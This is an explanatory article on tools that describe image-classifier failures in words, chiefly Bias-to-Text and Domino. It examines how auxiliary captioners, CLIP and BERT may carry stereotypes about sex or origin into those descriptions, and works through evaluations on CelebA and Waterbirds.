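# Failure explanations produced with auxiliary models, and the societal biases they can carry

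## What a failure description claims, and what it means for it to be biased

An image classifier is a model that assigns a label to a picture. Many classifiers label most pictures correctly but repeatedly fail on one particular kind, and their average accuracy hides this. Researchers have recently built tools that find such failures and describe them with a keyword or short phrase, such as "forest" or "man". A person can read the description in seconds and may be able to use it to fix the classifier. But the words come from other models, which learned to connect images with text from large datasets. These datasets contain stereotypes about sex, race and origin, which the models may learn and pass on to the descriptions.

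The standard example is a hair-colour classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities into "blond" and "not blond". Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. The classifier recognised 86.0% of the blond people as blond. For the blond people the classifier had missed, their tool, Bias-to-Text, returned "man" as the top keyword. Accuracy was only 38.2% on the images that match that keyword.

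### Where the word came from

The word "man" came from other models, because the classifier can output only "blond" or "not blond". First, a captioner wrote a sentence describing each photograph. A keyword extractor then picked out the words that recurred in the captions of the misclassified photographs. Finally, CLIP, an image-text encoder, tested whether each word fitted the misclassified photographs better than the correctly classified ones.

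An image-text encoder turns a picture or a phrase into a vector (a list of numbers) in one shared space, so that a picture lands near the phrases that describe it. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

The captioner and the encoder are auxiliary models, trained separately by other people for other purposes, that the tool uses to view, word or score the errors. The hair-colour model is the audited classifier, and the procedure that turns its errors into words is the explainer. The result is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one constructed after the classifier has finished training. The explainer is meant to name an error slice, a group of examples that share a trait and on which the classifier does worse than elsewhere. Usage varies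 a little, with *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) referring to population groups and *GH-ESD* (2025), a newer explainer that also relies on language and vision-language models, covering any "semantically coherent subsets" of the data.

The audited classifier contributed to the word "man" only by dividing the photographs into those it classified correctly and those it got wrong. If two classifiers of different construction got exactly the same photographs wrong, one because of the shape of the jaw and the other because of the lighting, Bias-to-Text would return the same keywords for both. Konforti and colleagues make this objection to a family of explainers, including Domino, which groups errors in CLIP's vector space and retrieves matching phrases. They argue that such explanations have no connection to the model's own inference and so can only approximate the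 source of an error. The objection limits what the method can establish, but a given description can still be correct. In at least one dataset, an outside description names a cause that researchers had planted.

### The test datasets

That dataset is Waterbirds. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the training set's waterbirds on water and 95% of its landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier can therefore do well in training by responding to the background. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most training examples but isn't part of what the label means, and a classifier that relies on it fails where the pattern doesn't hold. In the test set, they split each class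 of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Ordinary training, or ERM (empirical risk minimisation, which minimises average error and ignores groups), gave an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, which is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Kim and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on the waterbirds that such a classifier missed, they got "forest", "woods" and "bamboo".

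CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces with 40 attribute labels per image. Sagawa and colleagues used its "Blond Hair" and "Male" labels to set up the hair-colour task, in which 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% for the worst group. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels. A standard object classifier failed on its photographs of wardrobes from poor households, for which Bias-to-Text produced the word "cave".

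CelebA is much harder to interpret than Waterbirds, whose images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Blond men in CelebA may differ from blond women in haircut, make-up, clothing and pose as well as sex. "Male" is also an annotation, which can be wrong. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) puts its error rate at 4.20% for images that carry the label and 0.18% for those that don't. These rates are low for the collection; the rates for "Gray Hair" are 17.00% and 3.78%. How the original annotators assigned the values is unknown. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which uses the same hair-colour task, also warns that the labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate.

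### Association, reliance and remedy

A reader who sees "man" next to a list of blond people the classifier missed may take it in at least three ways. The weakest claim is association, which means that men are over-represented among the errors. The second is reliance, which means that the classifier's output depends on cues of sex. The third is remedy, a prediction that training on groups defined by sex will help.

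Kim and colleagues define bias purely by association. An attribute is a bias if the classifier often misclassifies images of a given class that have it. They then write about models that rely on unintended decision rules, and later use the keywords to retrain the classifier. Each step is natural enough, but each needs evidence that the previous one does not provide.

An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. A classifier that responds only to visible hair is run on 1,000 photographs of blond people, 800 women and 200 men. It misses 5% of people whose hair is visible and 90% of those whose hair is under a hat, regardless of sex. The men happen to wear hats far more often than the women.

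| Blond people | Hair | Photographs | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | in view | 720 | 36 |
| Women | under a hat | 80 | 72 |
| Men | in view | 80 | 4 |
| Men | under a hat | 120 | 108 |

Accuracy is 86.5% for women and 44% for men. Men are a fifth of the photographs and just over half of the errors, so being a man is strongly associated with error, but the classifier does not use sex. Giving blond men extra weight in training would not help, because hats would still hide their hair. At best, the classifier would learn to guess "blond" for men in hats, and would then misclassify more dark-haired men in hats. An explainer might return "hat" here, or "man", or both. Which one ranks first depends partly on what the captioner tends to include in its captions.

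Something similar happened in face recognition, where systems make more errors on women than on men. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) balanced the test images for how much the hairstyle covers the face, and the gap largely disappeared. This held for two face matchers and for images of both Caucasians and African-Americans. The original association was real, and women did get worse service from such systems, but someone trying to fix the problem would want to know the role hairstyle played.

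Testing for association is fairly easy. It requires labelling each image by sex and comparing error rates, preferably with labels that do not come from the auxiliary model that proposed the word. Interpreting the result takes some restraint. "Man" appears again among the candidate keywords that Kim and colleagues list for the Dollar Street wardrobes, with a modest score and an accuracy of zero on the images under it. Hardly anyone would conclude that the classifier fails to recognise wardrobes because of somebody's sex, since a more likely explanation is that a man is standing in front of the wardrobe. When the images are of faces, attributing the errors to sex feels natural, even though the evidence is of the same kind.

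It is harder to show that a classifier relies on sex. The ideal test would change the cues of sex in a photograph, leave everything else alone, including the hair, and check whether the output changes. If the hair classifier does rely on sex, it has probably learned to connect "woman" with blond hair, and "man" describes the people for whom that connection fails. Finding information about sex inside the classifier does not establish that the classifier uses it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that a medical imaging model may encode such characteristics, and that it was unclear how to establish whether the model uses them.

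Later measurements suggest that encoding is a bad guide to bias. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained one hair-colour classifier on 10,000 CelebA images that were nearly all blond women and non-blond men, with 25 exceptions of each kind, and another on a roughly balanced set. They fitted a logistic regression probe to predict sex from each classifier's internal features. The probe scored an AUC of 0.982 on the skewed classifier and 0.972 on the balanced one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). Sex was about equally easy to predict from both, but the balanced classifier had substantially higher worst-group accuracy. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) gives a similar result for age. It compared medical models from which a probe could predict a patient's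 age to within about nine years on average. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

Only a training run can settle the remedy claim. Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group and so needs a group label for every training image. On CelebA, with groups defined by hair colour and sex and with ordinary settings, it brought no improvement. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% because the network could fit the training images perfectly under either method. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% using the same groups, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with that penalty. They then replaced the "Male" label with "Wearing Lipstick", added four distractors such as eyeglasses,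 and still reached 78.9%. Lipstick is a proxy cue, a visible feature that is associated with a demographic trait but distinct from it. A repair can therefore fail with sensible groups and work with a stand-in for them, so its success is rather weak evidence about what the classifier was relying on.

### Three things called bias

The word "bias" causes similar confusion. In the title of the Bias-to-Text paper, it refers to the audited classifier, which errs more often on some groups than on others. The gap between 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA is a bias in this sense, and the explainer is meant to expose it.

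In another line of research, a biased explanation is one that is less accurate for some groups of people than for others. Accuracy is commonly measured as fidelity, or how closely an explanation reproduces the behaviour of the model it explains. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the fidelity of four explanation methods on tabular data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. With LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, fidelity for the worst-served group was 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points below average, depending on the dataset and the model. The worst-served group was not always the minority, and gaps remained after the researchers made the underlying model fairer. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six methods that score the importance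 of each word in a text, using five language models. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, quality measure and random seed, 3,647 (72.4%) showed a significant difference between male and female inputs, and 54.8% showed a considerable one. Disparities persisted in models that they trained from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences, identical except for the gendered words. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), one language model classified better than its predecessor but still had a sizeable explanation gap. For images, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes heat maps that were less well localised for men. None of these studies tests whether a captioner's stereotypes get into a keyword.

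In the auxiliary model, "bias" means those stereotypes. For reasons unrelated to the audited classifier, a captioner may mention sex more readily than headgear, or an encoder may place a face close to a word for someone's origin. The central question about these explainers is whether such learned associations enter the description of another model's errors. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues note that the captioning and scoring models may carry biases and advise users not to rely fully on the captions.

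The hair-colour example cannot show whether the explainer adds a bias of its own. The classifier really does fail on blond men, so a captioner with no particular leaning would yield "man", as would one that mentions sex at every opportunity. Recovering a known bias therefore reveals little about any bias the explainer adds. Cases where the demographic word does not match the classifier's errors are more informative. For example, Konforti and colleagues report that Bias-to-Text offered "native" and Domino offered "man" for errors on photographs of women.

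## Turning captions of misclassified images into keywords with Bias-to-Text

Bias-to-Text exists in two versions. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) presented the method in *Bias-to-Text* in May 2023 and applied it to image classifiers and to models that generate pictures from text. Kim and colleagues published it at a computer vision conference in June 2024 under its present title, *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. The procedure for classifiers is essentially the same in both versions, but some of the numbers differ, as does the emphasis when the authors discuss bias in their own tools.

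### From photographs to candidate words

The procedure starts with a trained classifier and a set of labelled images that it did not train on. For the hair-colour task, Kim and colleagues used CelebA's 19,867 validation images and a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, which Sagawa and colleagues had trained by ERM. They explained the errors one class at a time. For the blond class, they used the photographs of blond people that the network had classified as not blond.

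A captioner then writes a sentence about each photograph. The default captioner, ClipCap, passes CLIP's vector for the image to a language model, which continues from the vector as if it were the opening of a text. ClipCap was trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images and captions in which the compilers had replaced proper names with general terms. This probably explains some odd keywords, such as "actor", "person" and "premiere of comedy" for blond celebrities and "biological species" for waterbirds. A captioner trained on other data would have described these errors differently.

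Next, the keyword extractor YAKE ranks phrases in the captions by simple text statistics, such as how often a word occurs and which words appear near it, and returns up to 20 keywords of at most three words each. It removes duplicates only when they are very similar, so "clothing", "clothing style" and "outfit" all remain in the list for blond people. YAKE processes only the captions of the misclassified photographs, so at this stage it does not filter out words that the captioner puts into nearly every caption, whether the classifier was right or wrong.

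The whole procedure takes little compute. On one graphics card, captioning the CelebA validation set took about 30 minutes, extracting the keywords took five seconds, and scoring them took 33 seconds.

### The CLIP score

To weed out words that fit every image, Kim and colleagues compare each keyword with the misclassified and the correctly classified images of the class. For a keyword a and a set of images D, they define similarity as the average cosine similarity in CLIP's space:

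sim(a, D) = (1/|D|) Σ f_image(x) · f_text(a), with the sum running over the images x in D.

Here f_image and f_text are CLIP's vectors for the image and the keyword, both of length 1. The CLIP score is then

s(a) = sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct).

A high score means that the keyword fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. "Biological species", for example, appeared often in captions of misclassified waterbirds, but it fits any bird, and its score was −0.11.

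Since both terms are averages, one can also write the score as

s(a) = f_text(a) · (m_wrong − m_correct),

where m_wrong and m_correct are the average image vectors of the two sets. The difference in brackets is a single direction in CLIP's space, leading from the average success to the average error, and the score measures how far the word points that way. If CLIP places "man" too close to all faces by the same amount, the excess cancels in the subtraction. An excess that varies with hair length or make-up does not cancel if the misclassified people differ from the others in those respects. The number of errors drops out as well, so a classifier that misses 1% of waterbirds can get the same score for "forest" as one that misses 30%.

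The printed scores are almost certainly cosine differences multiplied by 100, a factor that CLIP's own sample code also applies to cosines. Plain cosine differences can't exceed 2 in size, but the tables range from 3.52 for "woman" on photographs of men to −6.38 for "toilet paper roll" on toilet tissue. A factor of 100 would also explain why every score in the CelebA and Waterbirds tables is, within rounding, a multiple of 1/64, which is the gap between neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers from 16 to 32. CLIP's image-text cosines tend to lie between about 0.16 and 0.32, so multiplying them by 100 puts them in that range. With this factor, a printed score of 1.22 is a cosine difference of about 0.012.

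In the 2024 version, Kim and colleagues keep keywords that score above roughly 1.0. In 2023, they used keywords with scores as low as 0.06 to write prompts and counted anything above 0.2 as highly biased. The cut-off greatly affects which words a user sees, as the hair-colour example shows.

### The blond class, worked through

The appendix lists 20 keywords for the blond people whom the classifier missed. These are eight of them, to be read against the class accuracy of 86.0%:

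| Keyword | Subgroup accuracy | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| man | 38.2% | 1.22 |
| player | 27.8% | 0.42 |
| person | 79.8% | 0.17 |
| artist | 69.6% | 0.16 |
| actor | 88.2% | 0.08 |
| hair | 91.2% | 0.02 |
| model | 95.5% | −0.19 |
| actress | 83.3% | −1.28 |

The main text of the 2024 version gives 1.06 for "man" instead of 1.22. With either figure, "man" is the only entry in the appendix list that passes the cut-off.

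Subgroup accuracy here is the classifier's accuracy on the images whose captions contain the keyword. The 38.2% is therefore its accuracy on images of blond people whose ClipCap captions contain the word "man", regardless of CelebA's own "Male" label. If the caption describes a blond man only as an "actor", his photograph counts only under "actor", where accuracy is slightly above the class average.

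The score depends on CLIP and the accuracy depends on the captioner, so the two columns can conflict. "Player", which Kim and colleagues (2023) read as "sports player", has the lowest accuracy in the list but only about a third of the score of "man". A score cut-off of 1.0 removes it, but they kept it and took "man" and "player" together as signs of gender bias. They also presented "hair" as a newly discovered bias against people with unusual hairstyles, although its score is close to zero and its accuracy is above average.

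The authors trained a gender classifier on a collection of faces from the data-sharing site Kaggle, and it recognised 98.0% of the women. For the women it missed, the top keywords were "shocked", with a score of 0.52 and an accuracy of 94.4%, and "player", with a score of 0.39 and an accuracy of 52.9%. Neither score reaches 1.0. The authors connected "shocked" with the stereotype that women smile more than men, and "player" with the idea that sport is for men. The low accuracy on images with "player" in the caption is a real finding, but the social explanation is the authors' own and the procedure does not test it.

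### Why the keyword names the group that fails

Bias-to-Text takes its keywords from misclassified images. The hair-colour classifier has probably learned to connect women with blond hair, a shortcut that gives the right answer for blond women but not for blond men, so the keyword is "man". For the same reason, the keywords are "forest" for waterbirds and "ocean" for landbirds, the reverse of the backgrounds that the classifier has learned to associate with these birds.

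Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, regard this as a defect. They argue that finding the opposite of a bias is different from finding the bias, and they offer an alternative called StaB. It lists the attributes visible in each training image with a vision-language model, keeps those that make a class more likely, and picks the one that carries the most information about the class. They compared the two methods on a set of faces with the classes "young" and "old", where most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. They varied the share of exceptions, meaning young men and old women. The top keywords were as follows:

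| Share of exceptions | Bias-to-Text (young / old) | StaB (young / old) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | glasses / jugglings | woman / man |
| 1% | man / hat | woman / man |
| 5% | man / woman | woman / man |

The instability of Bias-to-Text is a serious practical problem. It probably arises because, if there are hardly any young men in the images, a failure on young men hardly shows up, and the keywords describe whatever else the few errors have in common. At 0%, where sex and age coincided completely in the dataset, a user who got the keyword "glasses" would have had no hint that sex was involved.

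StaB is steadier, but it uses only the images and their class labels, not a classifier's output. It would return "woman" for this dataset even if the classifier ignored sex altogether. Bias-to-Text at least starts from a classifier's actual errors. Because the two methods measure different things, someone who confuses them may draw the wrong conclusion about which group needs help.

Bias-to-Text takes its keywords from captions, which seldom mention what is missing from a picture. If a classifier fails on people who wear no make-up, the captions are unlikely to include "no make-up", so the keyword will have to be something visible that those people share.

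### Testing whether the word follows the classifier

Kim and colleagues also ran Bias-to-Text on the same CelebA images with a second classifier, which Sagawa and colleagues had trained with group DRO and which recognised 93.7% of the blond people. The captioner and encoder stayed the same, but "man" and "player" disappeared from the keywords. Kim and colleagues present this result as a way of comparing models, but it is also evidence that "man" did not become a keyword only because ClipCap uses the word often. If it had, it should have appeared with both classifiers.

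This is fairly good evidence that the keyword depends on which images the classifier gets wrong. It does not distinguish sex from traits correlated with it, since a classifier that stopped relying on long hair might also lose the keyword "man". The result for Waterbirds was also less clear. With group DRO, the score of "ocean" for landbirds fell from 3.41 to 1.98, but the score of "forest" for waterbirds fell only from 2.12 to 1.83 and stayed well above the cut-off.

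Kim and colleagues also tested Bias-to-Text on images with a known, artificial cause of error. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C contains copies of them with added corruptions such as snow or frost. The researchers mixed corrupted and clean images and ran Bias-to-Text on the errors of a standard classifier. For snow, the top keywords were "snow falling" and "rain falling", with scores of 3.05 and 2.58. For frost, they were "room", "glass" and "window", and "frost" was not in the top ten. The researchers note that a frosted picture looks like a view through a window. That is reasonable, but the keyword then describes what the corruption resembles, and someone who took it literally would collect photographs of windows. All the frost keywords scored below 1.0, so the later cut-off would have rejected them.

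### Changing the captioner and the encoder

The keywords are less trustworthy if they depend heavily on the choice of captioner. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing ClipCap with four other captioners (BLIP, OFA, CoCa and BLIP-2) and checking which of nine keywords each one produced. All five captioners produced "forest" for waterbirds and "beach" for landbirds. Only ClipCap produced "surfer", and every captioner except ClipCap produced "bamboo". They conclude that the keywords vary in detail between captioners but are consistent for the most severe biases.

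Four of the captioners in the paper's comparison led to the demographic keyword "man" for the blond class, but OFA was an exception. The classifier's failure on blond men is large and well documented, yet a user with OFA would not have seen it among the keywords. The paper suggests combining several captioners, which should help with such omissions. It would help less if the captioners had all learned from similar web text to add the same unwarranted word.

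For the encoder, they varied the phrase around each keyword. CLIP was trained on whole captions, so users normally put a word in a template such as "a photo of a [word]". With four templates, the score of "forest" stayed between 1.81 and 2.28 and that of "woods" between 1.70 and 2.05. The scores of weak keywords moved about as much in absolute terms, with "wild" ranging from −0.06 to 0.45. The template therefore makes little difference to a strong keyword, but it can change the order of weak keywords and even the sign of their scores. The test covered only words from the waterbird class, so demographic words for faces may behave differently.

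All four templates use the same encoder, so they cannot reveal an association that CLIP has learned. Replacing the scoring model, as Kim and colleagues do in the 2024 version, is a better test, at least if the replacement was trained on different data. In the default set-up, CLIP's confirmation of a keyword is weaker evidence than it seems, because ClipCap builds its captions from CLIP's image vectors and the two models are therefore not independent.

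### How well the keywords pick out the right images

To support the CLIP score, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between it and subgroup performance on the waterbird class, meaning that the classifier does worse on images whose keywords score higher. Across all 20 waterbird keywords in their 2023 table, however, the correlation between score and accuracy is about −0.06. It is about −0.4 without "area" and "great bird", which have negative scores and an accuracy of 0.0%, probably because very few captions contain them. The −0.95 must therefore come from a different selection of keywords or a different measure of performance. The four highest-scoring keywords, "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch", do all have accuracies well below the class average of 75.6%.

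For a more direct test, Kim and colleagues had CLIP use the keywords to sort test images into groups, then compared the results with the group labels that come with the datasets. They did the same with Domino and with Failure Direction, which fits a linear boundary between correctly and incorrectly classified images in CLIP's space. Bias-to-Text scored far higher than both on blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, with areas under the ROC curve close to the maximum of 1.

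A related experiment on the training images gives an idea of how much of this success is due to the keywords. It measured precision (the share of images assigned to a group that belong there) and recall (the share of the group's images that the method finds), and combined them in an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Words given to CLIP | F1, CelebA | F1, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own group names | 0.96 | 0.35 |
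| Keywords from Bias-to-Text | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The keywords were an improvement on Waterbirds, because CLIP recognises a "forest" much more reliably than "land". They made no difference on CelebA, because CLIP can find the men once it is given the word "man", whether that word comes from Bias-to-Text or from the dataset's documentation. The authors also gave Bias-to-Text manual help that Domino did not get. They sorted the Waterbirds keywords into land and water backgrounds, and for CelebA they added "male", which is not among the 20 keywords.

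Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024), in *ViG-Bias*, got different results when they measured precision among the ten images that each method ranked highest in a slice. Bias-to-Text was slightly better than Domino on Waterbirds (92% against 90%) but much worse on CelebA, a dataset of faces (64% against 87%). Both sets of results can be right, because precision at ten ignores everything below the top ten images, while the area under the curve covers the whole ranking. But the claim that Bias-to-Text beats Domino by a large margin depends on the measure.

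Marani and colleagues also changed the procedure to use more information from the audited classifier. Before captioning each image, they used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contributed to a classifier's output, and blanked out the rest of the image. Precision rose from 64% to 70% on CelebA and from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds. These gains are modest, but the caption then describes the region that the classifier used, which partly answers the objection that the explainer uses no information about the classifier except its errors.

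In *Revisiting B2T*, an outside replication, El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues (2025) reran the experiments with the public code and some of their own. They confirmed that the method can extract bias keywords from captions of misclassified images and identify whether a word represents a bias, and that it outperforms other discovery methods. They only partly confirmed that the keywords improve CLIP as a classifier, and they rejected the claim that the method finds labelling errors in a dataset.

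Kim and colleagues had relied on that last claim to support the score. They added keywords to the phrases CLIP uses to recognise a class, so that "a photo of a landbird" became, for instance, "a photo of a landbird in the forest". Keywords with positive scores raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 80.0% on CelebA and from 50.3% to 61.7% on Waterbirds, while keywords with negative scores lowered it to 72.9% and 45.4%. Marani and colleagues measured a larger gain on CelebA, from 69.4% to 77.5%, and a smaller one on Waterbirds, from 51.0% to 55.0%.

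So the score seems to separate useful words from useless ones. But the keywords came from the errors of a ResNet-50, and the model that improved was CLIP. A word can help CLIP tell hair colours apart without being the reason another network failed. The authors also got good results by retraining a classifier with groups based on the keywords, and the same caution applies there.

### X-rays and satellite images

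Bias-to-Text can only find what its captioner can describe. Kim and colleagues tried ClipCap on chest X-rays and satellite images, using publicly available classifiers for both. It produced captions such as "broken nose" for the X-rays and "city from air" for the satellite images. The first is nonsense, and the second is too general to distinguish one error from another. Kim and colleagues conclude that such fields need their own captioners.

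A keyword like "broken nose" for errors on chest X-rays is a fairly harmless mistake, because readers can see at once that it is wrong and are unlikely to act on it. A wrong keyword for photographs of faces would be much harder to notice, since "man" or "woman" plausibly describes almost any subset of them.

### What the authors say about bias in their own tools

In the introduction to the 2023 version, Kim and colleagues call the captioner's inherent biases "a key challenge" because they can lead to incorrect keywords. They propose the CLIP score as the solution and write that comparing correct and incorrect images makes it robust to bias in the captioner. The abstract also presents the score as a way to avoid biases in captions.

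The Bias-to-Text paper qualifies this elsewhere. It concedes in a footnote that CLIP may have biases of its own, and later adds that the score doesn't help when the captioner leaves out the relevant word, as OFA did with "man". Its appendix adds that "the involvement of human juries remains crucial".

The abstract of the 2024 version no longer includes the claim of avoiding biases in captions and describes the score only as a way to validate keywords. Kim and colleagues also warn that both the captioner and the scoring model may be biased, and they ask for human judgement. This describes the score more accurately. It can reject a word that the captioner uses everywhere. It can also reject a word that the captioner wrongly attaches to the errors, provided that CLIP doesn't make the same mistake. If both models associate short hair with men, CLIP will give "man" a high score for a slice of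 short-haired women.

The 2023 experiments do not show how often that happens. Kim and colleagues illustrate the filtering of bad keywords with two examples, "biological species" for birds and "long" for generated pictures of blond celebrities, where the captions mentioned long hair but not short hair. They used a separate score for the generated pictures, so the bird phrase is the only example of filtering with the CLIP score. Testing this on pictures of people would require a group of faces misclassified for a known reason unrelated to sex or origin, and a captioner that still produces a demographic word for them.

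## Finding and naming error slices with Domino

Bias-to-Text analyses all of a classifier's errors on a class together. If a hair-colour classifier misses some blond people because the light is poor and others because they wear hats, the captions of both groups go to the same keyword extractor. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the images into groups, called slices, before naming them. It uses no captioner and picks a phrase for each slice from a list prepared in advance. The method needs only labelled images and the classifier's predictions, so it also works on a classifier that the user can query but whose internals they can't inspect.

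### Sorting the images

Domino first turns each input into a vector with an image-text encoder. For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues used CLIP. For chest X-rays and EEGs (recordings of brain activity), they trained encoders on thousands of examples paired with physicians' reports. Training on such pairs avoids captions like the "broken nose" that Bias-to-Text produced for X-rays, but it is possible only where the pairs exist.

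The later steps depend on these vectors. If the encoder gives two kinds of photograph nearly the same vector, Domino can put them in separate slices only if their labels or predictions differ, and then no phrase will describe what distinguishes them.

The slices come from a mixture model, which assumes that the data arose from several overlapping groups and estimates how likely each example is to belong to each group. For image i, the model uses the vector z_i, the true label y_i and the classifier's prediction ŷ_i. With S_j standing for membership of slice j, it maximises the log-likelihood

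ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ.

P(S_j) is the slice's share of all images. P(z_i | S_j) is a normal distribution with its own centre and spread for each slice, and it is high when the image resembles the rest of the slice in the encoder's space. The last two factors are the frequencies of the image's true label and predicted label within the slice. Together they favour slices in which nearly all images share the same label and prediction, such as blond people misclassified as not blond. Fitting alternates between estimating each image's memberships from the current slices and re-estimating the slices from those memberships.

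The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Suppose a misclassified photograph looks more like the images in slice A, where most predictions are right, than those in slice B, where most are wrong, so its vector is 20 times as probable under A. Suppose also that the wrong prediction has a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, and that the other factors are equal. With γ = 1, A's score is 20 × 0.1 = 2 and B's is 0.9, so the photograph is assigned mostly to A. With γ = 10, A's score is 20 × 0.1¹⁰, or 0.000000002, and B's is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the photograph is assigned almost entirely to B. With γ = 0, labels and predictions have no effect, and the model groups images by appearance alone.

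A high γ therefore gives slices full of errors that may have little in common, and a low γ gives coherent slices on which the classifier may perform well. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 and advise users to lower it when slices seem incoherent and raise it when they contain too few errors. The released code has separate weights for labels and predictions, and its documentation gives a default of 1 for both. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, a tutorial by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), used weights of 20 for faces and 40 for cars. Users who accept the defaults are thus running a rather different method from the one in the paper's experiments. The large weights are less extreme than they look, because with vectors of 128 numbers the appearance factor can differ between slices by many orders of magnitude.

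In the paper, the model fits 25 slices, which cover the whole dataset, including where the classifier does well. Domino returns the slices with the largest gap between labels and predictions, Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|, where p_c is the share of the slice that truly belongs to class c and p̂_c is the share the classifier assigns to it. This measure can miss errors that cancel out. If half of a slice is blond people classified as not blond and the other half is the reverse, the shares match and the gap is zero, although every prediction is wrong. To make such mixtures less likely, Domino starts each slice from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table of true labels against predicted ones. The released code returns only five slices by default, so a user may miss a failing group ranked sixth.

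### Choosing a phrase

To describe a slice, Domino averages the vectors of its images, weighted by how strongly each belongs to the slice. It then subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class. For a slice of blond people, this removes what CLIP registers in blond people generally and leaves what is particular to the slice. If t is the vector of a phrase, Domino returns the phrase with the largest value of

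t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class).

The formula has the same form as the CLIP score in Bias-to-Text, but Domino applies it to every phrase on a fixed list instead of to words from captions.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how much the result depends on that list. Let the first axis stand for "man" and the second for "dim light". A slice of misclassified blond people has a slightly higher share of men and a considerably higher share of dimly lit photographs than the class as a whole, so the difference vector is (0.05, 0.10).

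| Phrase | Vector | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| man | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.045 + 0.010 = 0.055 |
| dark photo | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.005 + 0.090 = 0.095 |

Domino returns "dark photo". If someone deletes that phrase from the list, it returns "man", although the images, the predictions and the slice are unchanged. The output doesn't reveal the problem, because "man" has the same score as before and Domino always returns the highest-scoring phrase, even when none fits. The slice does contain more men than the class does, so "man" isn't exactly false, but it describes the weaker of the two differences.

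Compound phrases can also add a person's sex to a description. The phrase "a dark photo of a man", placed at (0.6, 0.7), scores 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10, slightly more than "dark photo" alone. The "man" axis contributes only 0.03 of this score, but a reader can't tell that from the phrase.

### Where the phrases come from

For CelebA, Eyuboglu and colleagues started with 30 templates from a domain expert, such as "a photo of a ___ woman" and "a ___ photo of a man". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, filled the blanks to produce 100,000 phrases. They kept the 10,000 phrases with the lowest loss, roughly those BERT rated most probable.

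So even without a captioner, Domino uses a second auxiliary model, BERT, in addition to the encoder. If BERT rates different adjectives as probable for women and for men, the descriptions available for the two will differ before Domino processes any photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues did not measure whether this happens. Some templates also contain "man" or "woman", so the list may include a phrase about lighting only in a form that mentions sex.

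The tutorial uses a different list for the same dataset. Its six templates all refer to "a person", so a description can include "man" or "woman" only if a filled-in word supplies it. The two lists could therefore produce different descriptions of the same slice of dim photographs, with only the one from the paper's list mentioning sex.

For ImageNet, the researchers used the single template "a photo of ___" and filled it with the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. That list is less tailored to faces, but word frequency is a poor guide to which features of an image cause errors. For the medical data, they took candidate texts from physicians' reports (159,830 for X-rays and 41,258 for EEGs), so a description can mention only what physicians thought worth writing down.

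### The 2022 evaluation

Tools like Domino are hard to judge by their output because nobody has a full list of a classifier's failures. *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a Stanford AI Lab summary for general readers, notes that inspecting the slices a tool returns cannot show whether it missed an important one. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built classifiers to fail on slices they had chosen in advance and checked how often Domino found them.

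They produced the failures in three ways:

- For a rare slice, they cut a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, they tied the label to another attribute, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

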